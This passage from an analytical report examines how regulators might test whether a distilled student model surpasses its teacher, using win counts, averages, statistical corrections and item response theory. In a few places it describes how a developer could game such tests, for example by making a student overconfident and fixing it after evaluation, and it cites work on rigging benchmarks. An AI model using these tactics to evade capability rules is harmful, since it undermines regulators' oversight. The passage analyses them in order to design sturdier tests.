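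This pattern of strong reasoning and weak recall may be common among distilled students. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses an artificial world to separate facts from reasoning. Each "fact" was a random table that turned pairs of digits into other digits, so a model could only memorise it. The reasoning skill was combining several table lookups in a branching order, when the student had learned only to do them in a straight chain.

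In one study, researchers trained one teacher on extra tables and another on branching problems, then distilled each into a student that lacked the teacher's extra ability. Across four base models, students of the branching teacher solved 79% of problems with branching patterns that were new even to their teacher. Students of the other teacher correctly answered only 13% of questions about the extra tables. On real benchmarks, the same method raised maths scores by 6.5 points but did not improve factual recall.

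The training objective is partly the cause. Tang and Yang used reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each possible token by the student's probability for it. If the student gives a factually correct token almost no probability, that token hardly affects training. Forward divergence weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities instead, and when they switched to it, the student learned much more factual knowledge. This experiment doesn't explain phi-4, whose developers trained it on text, but it shows that distillation can transfer reasoning without transferring facts.

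If the task list includes factual recall, a small student will rarely dominate a large teacher, however good the student becomes at maths, coding or research. A developer could therefore stay within a dominance rule without cheating.

### False wins and the cost of preventing them

The any-win test errs in the opposite direction, flagging students that are no better than their teachers. If two models have equal ability and the test compares raw scores on five tasks, the student will score higher on at least one by chance about 97% of the time, ignoring ties.

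Requiring a statistically significant lead helps, but not enough when there are many tasks. Suppose a win counts only if a lead that large would occur less than 5% of the time between equal models. The chance of no false win on one task is 0.95, so with $k$ independent tasks the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If the student and teacher are equally good at every task, and each independent comparison has a 5% chance of showing a false difference, the chance of at least one false difference is 23% for 5 tasks and 64% for 20. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* gives the same calculation for a geneticist who compares 20 genes. The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors allows a 2.5% chance of error in each direction, so the student's chance of at least one false win over 20 tasks would be 40%. These chances are lower when results are related. In a simulation by Mandujano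 Reyes, six overlapping comparisons among four equal models gave at least one false result 19% of the time, compared with 26% if they had been independent.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tasks, each win must meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%, and the chance of any false win falls to about 5%. The Holm method is less strict. It applies the same threshold to the clearest result, a slightly easier one to the next clearest, and so on until a result fails. Holm can find more wins when the student must win a majority of tasks, but it makes no difference when a single win is enough, because that test depends only on the clearest result.

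The correction also hides real wins. Suppose the student's 6-point lead in maths, measured on 500 questions with a standard error of 2 points, is real.

| | Lead needed, in standard errors | Chance of detecting the lead | Questions needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.6 | 92% | about 340 |
| Bonferroni, 20 tasks | 2.8 | 59% | about 730 |

The chance of missing the lead rises from 8% to 41%, and the test needs more than twice as many questions to make up for it. The formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a similar multiplier, 2.1, for 40 comparisons. Kotawala also found that 11 of 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard had too few questions to resolve the gaps they displayed, even before any correction. One gap of 0.46 points, on more than 10,000 questions, was significant under one standard test but not another. An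 any-win rule would have to name the exact statistical test, because otherwise a student's legality could depend on which one the tester chose.

Correction may also be too cautious. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains that it is designed for the case where every apparent difference is due to chance. Real results are a mixture of true and false differences, and a student and teacher are unlikely to be equal on every task. Correction also gives the developer a reason to ask for more tasks, because each added task makes it harder to show a difference on the others.

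Retesting is a better option. The tester could run all 20 tasks with the uncorrected threshold, then retest only the tasks on which the student seems to be ahead, writing 500 new questions for each, and count only the wins that appear both times. A student equal to its teacher on a given task would pass both stages 0.25% of the time, the same rate as with Bonferroni. The chance of detecting the 6-point lead would be 84% instead of 59%.

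Adding questions doesn't fix a faulty task, however. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes a small student that beat its teacher at rating how urgent a text was, but only because the answer key was skewed. If most of the answers in a key are the same, a model can score well by overusing that answer. A larger set of questions with the same skew would make the false win look more certain. When a verdict depends on a single task, someone should read the student's answers before accepting the verdict.

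### How the task list changes the count

The number of wins depends on how the regulator divides abilities into tasks. Suppose the regulator splits the factual recall task in the worked example into separate tests of history, geography and biography, and the teacher wins all three. The student still wins maths, science and hacking, but the teacher now wins four of the seven tasks, so the majority moves from the student to the teacher even though neither model has changed.

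Merging tasks can hide a student's win. The student scores 83% in coding and 30% in hacking, and the teacher scores 88% and 25%. If the regulator combines coding and hacking into one "computing" task with equal weight, both models score 56.5%, and the student's lead in hacking disappears. If the regulator merged all the tasks into one, all three tests would only compare averages.

Splitting tasks makes an any-win verdict more likely and dominance less likely, because each model has more tasks on which it could score higher. Merging tasks has the opposite effect. Adding exact copies of a task changes neither verdict, but it does change a majority count.

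Many published benchmarks are near-copies of others. Abdin and colleagues list both HumanEval and HumanEval+, a stricter version of the same coding test, and both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Merging each pair would change phi-4's record from 2 wins out of 13 to 2 out of 11, so it would still fail the majority test. The choice of benchmarks matters much more. On a list of only GPQA, MATH and MMLU-Pro, phi-4 would win two out of three and pass.

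Rankings of larger groups of models also shift. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, added copies of existing benchmarks to a ranking of 354 model configurations. The models moved by an average of 1.95 places when all benchmarks had equal weight, but only 0.63 places when benchmarks with similar descriptions were given less weight.

A majority test works like an election in which each task counts as one vote. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) makes the same comparison and notes that tasks, unlike people, have no automatic right to an equal vote. A regulator could give related tasks less weight, but task-by-task tests were supposed to avoid weighting. It would be simpler to publish a fixed list before training begins, with one entry for each ability the rule is meant to cover. The list would still depend on judgement, but the developer couldn't adjust it after seeing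 the scores.

### Students that overshoot their teachers

Phi-4 surpassed its teacher in a few areas and fell behind in the rest. In *Beyond the Teacher*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained students that came much closer to surpassing their teachers in every area, though some later lost their lead. The researchers distilled a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 2-billion-parameter one, and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model into the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. They used on-policy distillation, in which students learn from their own attempts. Some tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it on a table.

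Zhong and colleagues tested the students on 274 ALFWorld tasks after every five training updates. The Gemma student started at 16.5%, against 68.9% for its teacher. It climbed to 82.8%, then fell to 73.7% by the end of training. The Qwen student rose from 11.6% to 86.1%, passing its teacher's 80.0%, and finished at 80.7%. The researchers call this pattern distillation overshoot.

At their peaks, both students solved 57.4% of the tasks that their teachers usually failed, while the Qwen and Gemma teachers solved 16.0% and 4.7%. The students also solved 93.2% and 94.5% of the tasks that their teachers usually solved. The gap on the teachers' failures overstates the students' lead, because Zhong and colleagues chose those tasks based on the teachers' mistakes. The overall scores are a fairer comparison, but they also come from saved versions of the students picked for their high test scores.

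The explanation they give is that training does two things at different speeds. It repairs the student's weak decisions, and it erodes good decisions that the teacher would not have made. For a given token $v$, the slope of the training loss is

$$p(v) - q(v)$$

where the slope is taken with respect to the student's raw score for that token, $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ is the teacher's. Whenever the student likes a token more than the teacher does, training pushes it down, whether or not it led to success.

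In one Qwen example, the student had to heat an apple. Its probability of going to the microwave rose from almost zero to 87% by the fifteenth update. Once there, its probability of heating the apple fell from 82% to 58%, since the teacher gave that action only 8%. The repair of the first step was enough for the student to succeed despite the erosion of the second. After the student's performance peaked, erosion began to outweigh repair, and the average probability of successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured fell from 36% to 12% within five updates.

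Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a job that requires two correct decisions. The teacher gets each decision right 83% of the time, so it succeeds on about 69% of attempts. The student starts at 99% on one decision and 10% on the other, so it succeeds on about 10% of attempts. In the example, the student's weak decision improves much faster than its strong one declines, and its success rate rises to 82% before settling at the teacher's 69%. Zhong and colleagues chose these speeds for illustration and did not estimate them from data. In this model, a student can temporarily surpass its teacher only if it starts out better at one of the decisions.

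They then changed the training to protect the student's own strengths. When an attempt succeeded, the new method ignored the teacher on any action the teacher rated less likely than the student did, and pushed the action's probability back up if it fell below 50%. The table compares the Qwen teacher with three versions of its student on the six kinds of household job.

| | Pick up | Look | Clean | Heat | Cool | Pick up two | Any-win | Majority | Dominance |
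|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 98.3 | 80.6 | 74.7 | 53.0 | 72.5 | 95.1 | | | |
| Student, end of ordinary training | 99.4 | 77.4 | 71.3 | 67.5 | 69.6 | 94.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Student, peak of ordinary training | 97.2 | 90.3 | 86.8 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 86.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Student, protected training | 99.4 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 77.8 | 90.6 | 97.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the end of ordinary training, the student leads on only two kinds of job and fails the majority test, although its overall success rate is slightly higher than the teacher's. It trails on four kinds, each by less than 4 points. Each kind has about 46 tasks on average, so each loss amounts to no more than a task or two, and a majority test that ignored insignificant differences would probably not count them.

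The student with protected training dominates its teacher, and it also leads on separate benchmarks of online shopping and simulated science experiments. The Gemma version also dominates its teacher, though it ties on one kind of household job and leads by only 0.6 points on the science benchmark. A much smaller student can therefore dominate its teacher across several tasks, but all of these tasks involve acting step by step in a text simulation, and none tests factual recall.

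### Losses that the scores miss

A student can also lose abilities that aren't on the task list. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that research on distillation relies on a hidden assumption. If $m$ is the main score and $c$ is some other ability, researchers tend to treat

$$m(S) \approx m(T) \implies c(S) \approx c(T)$$

as true for a student $S$ and teacher $T$. But two models can solve the same share of problems while differing in which ones they solve, how sure they are of their answers and how they react to unusual wording. Training matches the student to the teacher only on the outputs that the developer chose to compare, and other abilities can drift. Wang calls the difference an off-metric loss and defines it as an average distance between the two models' behaviour. With $n$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ on which the ability matters,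 a tester can estimate it as

$$\Delta_c \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(o_T(x_i),\, o_S(x_i)\big)$$

Here $o_T(x_i)$ and $o_S(x_i)$ are what the tester observes about the teacher and the student on input $x_i$, and $d$ measures how far apart they are. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the tester could observe each model's stated confidence on ambiguous questions.

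Wang collects nine kinds of loss from earlier research. Some of the main ones are below.

| Kind of loss | What can get worse while the main score holds |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong, and declining to give it |
| Robustness | Performance on unfamiliar, reworded or deliberately misleading inputs |
| Process | Checking its own work and recovering from its own mistakes |
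| Grounding | Choosing good evidence and citing it accurately |
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones |
| Diversity | Coverage of rare cases and minority views |

These losses can be large. Wang cites a study of distilled models for code. In the worst cases, the students' performance under adversarial attack fell 285% more than the teachers', and differences in behaviour that did not show up in accuracy scores reached 62%.

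A regulator can't use Wang's formula directly to test whether a student has surpassed its teacher, because the formula measures how much the two differ but not which is better. $\Delta_c$ is large whether the student is much better or much worse calibrated than its teacher. Wang accepts that not every difference is a loss and asks developers to state which ones are harmful, acceptable or intended. A test for surpassing would need a separate score for each model, such as the gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

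Even with such a score, calibration shouldn't be a separate task in a dominance test. Suppose a student beats its teacher in all five areas of the worked pair but is 95% confident in answers that are right only 80% of the time. If its teacher is better calibrated, adding calibration as a sixth task would stop the student from dominating, so the rule would permit the student. A developer could exploit this by making a student overconfident and correcting it after the test. One common fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number and leaves its preferred answers unchanged. Poor calibration matters when it makes a model waste hours on a bad plan, but that would lower the student's success rate on a test of long projects.

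The case for counting robustness is stronger, because a lead that disappears when someone rewords the questions came partly from familiarity with the test. Suppose that on reworded maths problems the student falls from 80% to 68%, and the teacher falls from 74% to 72%. If half of the test consists of reworded problems, the student scores 74% and the teacher 73%, so the 6-point lead shrinks to 1. The regulator should therefore include varied questions in every task. Making robustness a separate task would have the same flaw as making calibration one, since a single weakness could excuse a student that was better at everything else.

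Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Being more vulnerable to them than its teacher doesn't make a student less capable, and it may make the student more dangerous. The same is true of leaking more private training data. These weaknesses are good reasons to restrict a model, but they shouldn't count as evidence that it has not surpassed its teacher.

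## Averaging the scores

Unlike a count of wins, an average takes the size of every gap into account, and it almost always picks a winner. To calculate it, the regulator gives each task a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. The student's lead is then

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,(s_i - t_i)$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the student's and teacher's scores on task $i$. A plain average gives every task the same weight, $1/k$.

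In the worked pair, the student averages 51.8 across all five scores and the teacher averages 55.6. Without factual recall, the student averages 62.25 and the teacher 59.5, so the student is ahead.

The verdict depends on whether factual recall should count, and asking more questions wouldn't settle that. With 500 questions in each area, each gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so the average gap has a standard error of about 0.9 points across five areas and about 1 point across four. The teacher's 3.8-point lead across all five areas and the student's 2.75-point lead without factual recall are therefore both statistically clear.

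### The tipping point

A regulator could also keep factual recall but give it less weight. Let $w$ be its weight, and let the other four areas share the rest equally. The student's average lead in those four areas is 2.75 points, so

$$L = 2.75(1 - w) - 30w = 2.75 - 32.75w$$

The student leads whenever $w$ is below $2.75/32.75$, or about 8.4%. A plain average gives factual recall a weight of 20%. The student leads only if recall counts for less than about 37% as much as each of the other areas.

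This tipping point is uncertain because, with 500 questions, the plausible range for the student's maths lead was 2 to 10 points. A true lead of 2 points would put the tipping point at 5.5%, and a lead of 10 would put it at 11.1%. If a rule gave recall 8% of the weight, the verdict could depend on which maths questions the tester chose.

If each model wins at least one task, a regulator can give either model the higher average by putting enough weight on the tasks that model wins.

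An average also lets a weakness on one task hide a strength on another. Suppose further training raised the student's hacking score from 30% to 48%, almost twice the teacher's 25%. Its plain average would rise to 55.4, still below the teacher's 55.6, so the rule would permit the student. If the student instead memorised an encyclopaedia and its recall rose from 10% to 30%, its average would be 55.8, above the teacher's. The rule would forbid it even though it had become no better at maths, science, coding or hacking.

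### Other ways to combine the scores

Leaderboards often normalise scores before averaging them, so that a task with widely spread scores doesn't count for more than the rest. One method sets the weakest model in a reference group to 0 on each task and the strongest to 100. Suppose the group's scores span 80 points in factual recall and 20 points in every other area. The student's 30-point deficit in recall becomes 37.5 points, while its 6-point lead in maths becomes 30. On average, the student is now 3.5 points ahead. If the group's recall scores spanned only 40 points, the teacher would be 4 points ahead. The choice of reference group therefore indirectly sets how much each task counts.

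The median, or middle score, is much less sensitive than the mean to one bad result. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how well models use financial tools, uses nine measures of performance. It calculates that if one model's pass rate fell from 0.53 to zero, the model's mean would drop from about 0.79 to 0.73, while its median would stay at 0.83. In the worked pair, the student's median is 56 and the teacher's is 51, and the student would keep that lead even if it got every factual question wrong.

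A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins, averaged over the tasks. Its average rank is its average position on those tasks. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting, shows that the two always put models in the same order, because with $M$ models

$$\text{win rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{average rank} - 1}{M - 1}$$

With only a student and a teacher, the win rate is the share of tasks won, so it gives the same result as the majority test. Adding other models can change that result. Suppose the regulator adds two models that score 20% and 30% in factual recall but are worse than both the student and the teacher at everything else. The student drops from second to fourth in recall, and its average rank becomes 1.8, compared with the teacher's 1.6. The teacher now leads, although neither its scores nor the student's have changed.

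| Method | Leader in the worked pair | What a large loss on one task does |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Teacher, 55.6 to 51.8 | Lowers the mean by a fifth of the loss |
| Weighted mean, with 5% on recall | Student, 59.6 to 58.5 | Lowers the mean in proportion to the task's weight |
| Normalised mean, with the 80-point span | Student, by 3.5 | Counts for less if the reference group's scores are widely spread |
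| Median | Student, 56 to 51 | Nothing, if the task was already below the middle |
| Win rate, two models | Student, 60% to 40% | Counts as one loss, whatever its size |
| Average rank, four models | Teacher, 1.6 to 1.8 | Counts for more if other models score in between |

HELM, a widely used collection of benchmarks, first used win rates because its tasks had different kinds of score. Its 2025 edition switched to mean scores because its developers were concerned that win rates depended on which models were compared and could change with small differences in scores.

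Win rates are harder to rig than means, according to Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* They calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard, assuming that the training produced perfect scores. For a typical model on a 57-subject exam, the developer would need to train on 16 subjects under the mean and 44.5 under the win rate. This protection comes largely from having many competitors, with 22 models on that exam and 4,507 on a second benchmark. When one student is compared with one teacher, the student needs to win only a majority of the tasks. A developer trying to comply with a ban would also want to keep its student's score down, not raise it.

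### A student that beat its teacher on average

*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) reported that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen student had surpassed its 30-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. The student averaged 76.11% over six sets of maths problems, and the teacher averaged 73.82%.

In the usual form of on-policy distillation, the gap between the two models' probabilities for a token determines how strongly training adjusts the student. Fang and colleagues found that, with a smaller student and teacher, these gaps were 3.5 times larger for style tokens, such as "let's" and formatting marks, than for mathematical ones. Their method bases the strength of each adjustment on how the student has changed since its original pretraining, and uses the teacher only to check the direction. The same 8-billion-parameter student reached only 65.74% with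 the usual method. When they removed the teacher's check for a smaller student, it ended up producing about six tokens of nonsense per answer and scored zero on everything.

| Problem set | Problems | Student | Teacher | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 80.42 | 77.08 | +3.34 |
| AIME25 | 30 | 68.96 | 60.00 | +8.96 |
| AIME26 | 30 | 67.50 | 72.29 | −4.79 |
| HMMT25 | 30 | 48.75 | 42.50 | +6.25 |
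| AMC23 | 40 | 97.34 | 95.31 | +2.03 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 93.70 | 95.74 | −2.04 |
| Plain average | | 76.11 | 73.82 | +2.29 |

The student wins four of the six sets, so it also passes the majority test but does not dominate its teacher. Several reasonable changes to the weights would reverse the result.

| Weighting | Student's lead |
|---|---|
| Every set equal | +2.29 |
| Every problem equal | −0.80 |
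| AIME25 left out, the rest equal | +0.96 |
| AIME25 and HMMT25 left out, the rest equal | −0.37 |
| AIME26 only | −4.79 |

Weighting every problem equally puts 76% of the total weight on MATH500, above that set's tipping point of 61%. The plain average counts each AIME problem almost 17 times as much as a MATH500 problem, which may be sensible because the contest problems are harder and both models solve nearly all of MATH500. AIME26 may also deserve extra weight because it is the only contest held after the teacher's release, so its answers are less likely to have been in either model's original training data. The teacher leads if AIME26 gets more than 44% of the weight.

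The lead may also be due to chance. Four of the six sets have only 30 problems each. Fang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem, but that doesn't make up for having so few problems. If the difference between the two models' success rates has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across contest problems, those four sets alone would give the six-set average a standard error of about 1.8 points. The 2.29-point lead would then not be statistically significant.

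These results support a narrow claim that the student matched its teacher at maths, and perhaps slightly surpassed it. They don't show which model would have the higher average if the tests also covered coding, science or factual recall.

### Arrow's theorem

It would help if some method of combining scores were clearly the fairest. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that, for elections in which voters rank three or more candidates, no method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to AI by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. The conditions then become:

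- No single task always decides the final order.
- If every task ranks model A above model B, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two, and not on any other model.
- The method produces a consistent ranking whatever the results on the tasks.

No method that uses only the rankings can meet all four conditions. Majority counts meet the first three, but they can rank models in a circle, as they did in the chain of three models where the last lost to the first. Win rates never produce a circle, but they break the third condition, which is why adding two weak models changed which model led in the worked pair.

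The theorem doesn't apply when comparing one student with one teacher, because it needs at least three candidates. For two, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a more encouraging result that Kenneth May proved in 1952. Majority rule is the only method that works for every pattern of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both candidates equally, and lets any vote that changes sides break a tie. This is a good argument for the majority test if the regulator knows only who won each task and considers the tasks equally important. A regulator who thinks maths matters more than factual recall would reject the condition that all voters, here the tasks, be treated equally.

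Arrow's theorem also doesn't apply to methods that use comparable scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, the economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains even with numerical scores, unless one voter's scores can be compared with another's. For benchmarks, the regulator must be able to say how a point in maths compares with a point in factual recall. If it can, a weighted average meets all four conditions.

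The same gap in percentage points can mean different things on different tasks. On MATH500, the student scores only 2 points below its teacher but makes almost 50% more errors (6.3% against 4.3%). On AIME26, it trails by more than twice as many points but makes only 17% more errors. One response is to estimate each task's difficulty and fit the models' abilities on a common scale. Another is to replace scores with grades, such as "novice", "competent" and "expert", and compare the models' median grades. With an odd number of tasks, this also meets Arrow's conditions, but only if "expert" represents the same standard in every subject.

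Another objection to the theorem is that benchmarks don't produce every possible pattern of results. The philosopher Susan Hurley made a similar point about moral values, arguing that a value's ranking of the options can't change the way a voter's can. The results of a finished benchmark are also fixed. But a regulator has to write the rule before seeing the students it will apply to, so it can't assume their results will follow a convenient pattern.

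In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked models on the 57 subjects of an exam by measures such as accuracy, speed and length of answer. In 41% of the combinations of models and measures they tried, the rankings in every subject had a structure that prevents circles under majority rule. But when they searched for circles among three measures, they found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. These circles came from weighing accuracy against speed and length, which conflict more than most abilities do. In the study of cheating, where the subjects were the voters, one model beat every other by majority on both benchmarks.

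### Varied tasks make the verdict less stable

Zhang and Hardt also tested averages, which Arrow's theorem doesn't cover. They mixed random answers into some tasks' answer keys, which shrinks all the score gaps between models on such a task by the same proportion. The models stay in the same order on that task, but the task counts for less in the average. The experiment therefore measures how much changing the tasks' weights can change the final ranking.

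Researchers compared seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks, along with some artificial ones for reference. The more the tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more reweighting them could change the final ranking, with a correlation of 0.96. The most varied of the seven benchmarks combined six tasks, including science questions, maths and common sense. Even when every task had to keep at least half its weight, the researchers found weights that reversed the order of 13% of all pairs of models and moved one model about 45 places in a ranking of 100. They searched for the weights that would do the most damage, so an ordinary disagreement over weights would usually change the ranking less.

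This is a serious problem for tests of whether a student has surpassed its teacher, because a distilled student's strengths often differ from its teacher's. A regulator could get a stable verdict by testing only maths, but that wouldn't measure the student's other abilities. A broad set of tasks would reveal more about the student, but the verdict would depend more on how the tasks are weighted.

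### Choosing weights for a purpose

The usual reply is that weights are not arbitrary if they serve a stated purpose. A bank choosing a model has good reason to give more weight to reading accounts than to solving olympiad problems. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach and examines which public benchmarks provide useful evidence of a model's value in financial services.

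A rule against self-improvement exists to stop each model from helping to build a better one, so the weights in the average should reflect how much each ability contributes to AI research. Coding and maths would probably count for a lot. Factual recall would count for little, because a model doing research can usually look facts up. Hacking would also count for little, even though it may be the student's most dangerous ability, so a separate rule would have to cover it.

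This purpose narrows the choice of weights, but it may not determine which model scores higher. Suppose the regulator gives coding 40% of the weight, maths 30%, science 20%, and factual recall and hacking 5% each. The teacher in the worked example then leads the student by 0.45 points. If coding and maths swap weights, the student leads by 0.65 points. Both sets of weights seem reasonable for AI research.

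One solution is to publish a range of weights before training begins and declare a winner only if the same model leads throughout the range. For example, the regulator might allow up to 10% for factual recall and 15% to 40% for each other area. In the worked pair, the result would range from a 2.35-point lead for the teacher to a 3.9-point lead for the student, so the test would be inconclusive. The regulator would then need to specify in the rule whether the student is permitted after an inconclusive result.

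The regulator could narrow the range by giving many models real AI research tasks, finding which benchmark scores best predict success, and weighting the benchmarks accordingly. The sample would have to include distilled students, because factual recall and research ability may rise together in models trained from scratch. Weights based only on those models could give recall too much weight, and a student with strong reasoning and poor recall would then get a low average even if it was better than its teacher at research.

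## Placing both models on one ability scale

An ability scale estimates how hard each test is and gives each model the one number that best explains its scores. An average of the scores doesn't account for test difficulty.

### Item response theory

The method comes from school testing. Suppose Ann scores 80% on an easy exam and Ben scores 60% on a hard one. Their marks alone don't show who is the better pupil. But if a group of pupils sat both exams and averaged 85% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one, Ben did better than that group and Ann did worse.

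Item response theory turns this reasoning into a statistical model. It gives each pupil an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\delta$, and assumes that the chance of a right answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A pupil whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises towards 100% for more able pupils and falls towards 0% for less able ones. Many versions also give each question a slope, which sets how sharply the question separates pupils whose ability is just above its difficulty from those just below.

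AI benchmarks differ from school exams in ways that may affect the statistics. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and that the test-takers' abilities may form clusters. Distillation probably adds to the clustering, because one teacher can have dozens of similar students.

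### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies item response theory to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index currently covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

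where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope.

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so Epoch estimates them all together from the recorded scores. If models that do well elsewhere score poorly on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty goes up, and a good score on it counts as evidence of greater ability. Two models' ability numbers can be compared even if the models took different tests, as long as enough other models have scores that link those tests.

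The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predictions would stay the same if we added 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. So Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures every other model relative to those two. Its *FAQ* notes that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete.

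Before fitting, Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. GPQA has four options per question, so phi-4's 56.1% would become 41.5% and GPT-4o's 50.6% would become 34.1%, which widens the student's lead from 5.5 points to 7.3. Epoch also takes the highest score on each benchmark when a model has several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning. That suits a comparison of models at their best, but it favours a teacher with eight tested settings over a student with one, because the highest of several scores is partly luck.

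### The test it gives

Epoch's fit produces thousands of draws, each a full set of abilities, difficulties and slopes that could plausibly have produced the scores. The published ability is the average over these draws, with a 90% credible interval that leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

A surpassing test follows directly. The student has surpassed the teacher if

$$P(C_{\text{student}} > C_{\text{teacher}}) > 0.95$$

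or whatever threshold the regulator chooses. The tester counts the draws in which the student's ability is higher. If the student leads in 3,900 out of 4,000 draws, the probability is 97.5%.

The published intervals aren't enough for this calculation. In figures from 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 at 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2, with an interval from 153.1 to 164.1. The intervals overlap almost completely, but both extend about 3 points below the estimate and 8 points above it, which suggests that the two models share much of the uncertainty. If the hardest benchmarks are harder than Epoch estimated, for example, both abilities should be higher. An error that moves the student and teacher together doesn't affect which one is ahead, so the tester has to compare them within each draw.

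### A student with uneven scores

Two of Epoch's benchmarks show how being good at one thing and poor at another affects a student's single ability score. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

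Suppose a student scores 72% on ARC-AGI, as expected of a model with an ability of 150, but 39% on WeirdML, as expected of a model with an ability of 140. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the best single estimate of the student's ability is about 148.5. A model with that ability would be expected to score 66% on ARC-AGI and 56% on WeirdML, which differ from the student's real scores by 6 and 17 percentage points. Lowering the estimate by one point would reduce the WeirdML error by only 2 percentage points and increase the ARC-AGI error by almost 5.

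Now suppose the teacher scores 58% and 53%, both of which match an ability of about 147.

| | ARC-AGI | WeirdML | Plain average | Ability, if equally noisy | Ability, if ARC-AGI is three times as noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 72% | 39% | 55.5% | 148.5 | 144 |
| Teacher | 58% | 53% | 55.5% | 147 | 147 |

The averages are equal, but the student has the higher ability in one case and the teacher in the other. (Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a real comparison would use more benchmarks.)

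There is a general pattern behind this. Once other models have settled the slopes, difficulties and noise levels, a model's fitted ability is roughly the value of $C$ that solves

$$\sum_b \frac{\alpha_b}{\sigma_b^2}\,\big(y_b - \mu_b(C)\big) = 0$$

where $y_b$ is its real score on benchmark $b$, $\mu_b(C)$ is its expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise. Expected scores rise with $C$. If two models have taken the same benchmarks, the one with the higher total of $\alpha_b y_b / \sigma_b^2$ therefore gets the higher ability. The ability scale is close to a weighted average, with weights that come from the statistics instead of a person's judgement.

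Those weights don't reflect the rule's purpose. If both benchmarks are equally noisy, a point on WeirdML counts only 38% as much as a point on ARC-AGI, even though WeirdML's machine-learning problems are closer to the research that could produce a better model.

In the worked pair, the student has the higher average when factual recall gets less than about 37% of the weight given to each other area. On an ability scale with equal noise across areas, the student would rank higher if recall's slope were less than about 37% of the others'. With equal slopes, the student would rank higher if recall scores were more than about 1.65 times as noisy as the others.

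The noise condition could easily arise with distilled students. In the index, $\sigma_b$ includes any departure from the score that general ability predicts, even one caused by a real strength or weakness. If many students reason well but remember few facts, their recall scores will fit the scale badly, so the estimated noise will rise and recall will count for less in every comparison.

### CAISI's simpler scale

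The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre within NIST, also uses item response theory. Its version gives each question a difficulty but no slope. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted this version to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five domains equally: hacking and cyber defence, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

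Without slopes, the result is even closer to an average. If two models answer the same questions, the one with the higher weighted share of right answers always gets the higher ability. For the worked pair, with equal weight on all five areas, the teacher would be ahead, as it is on the plain average. The scale adds information only when the two models have answered different questions, or when the regulator wants to know how large a lead is.

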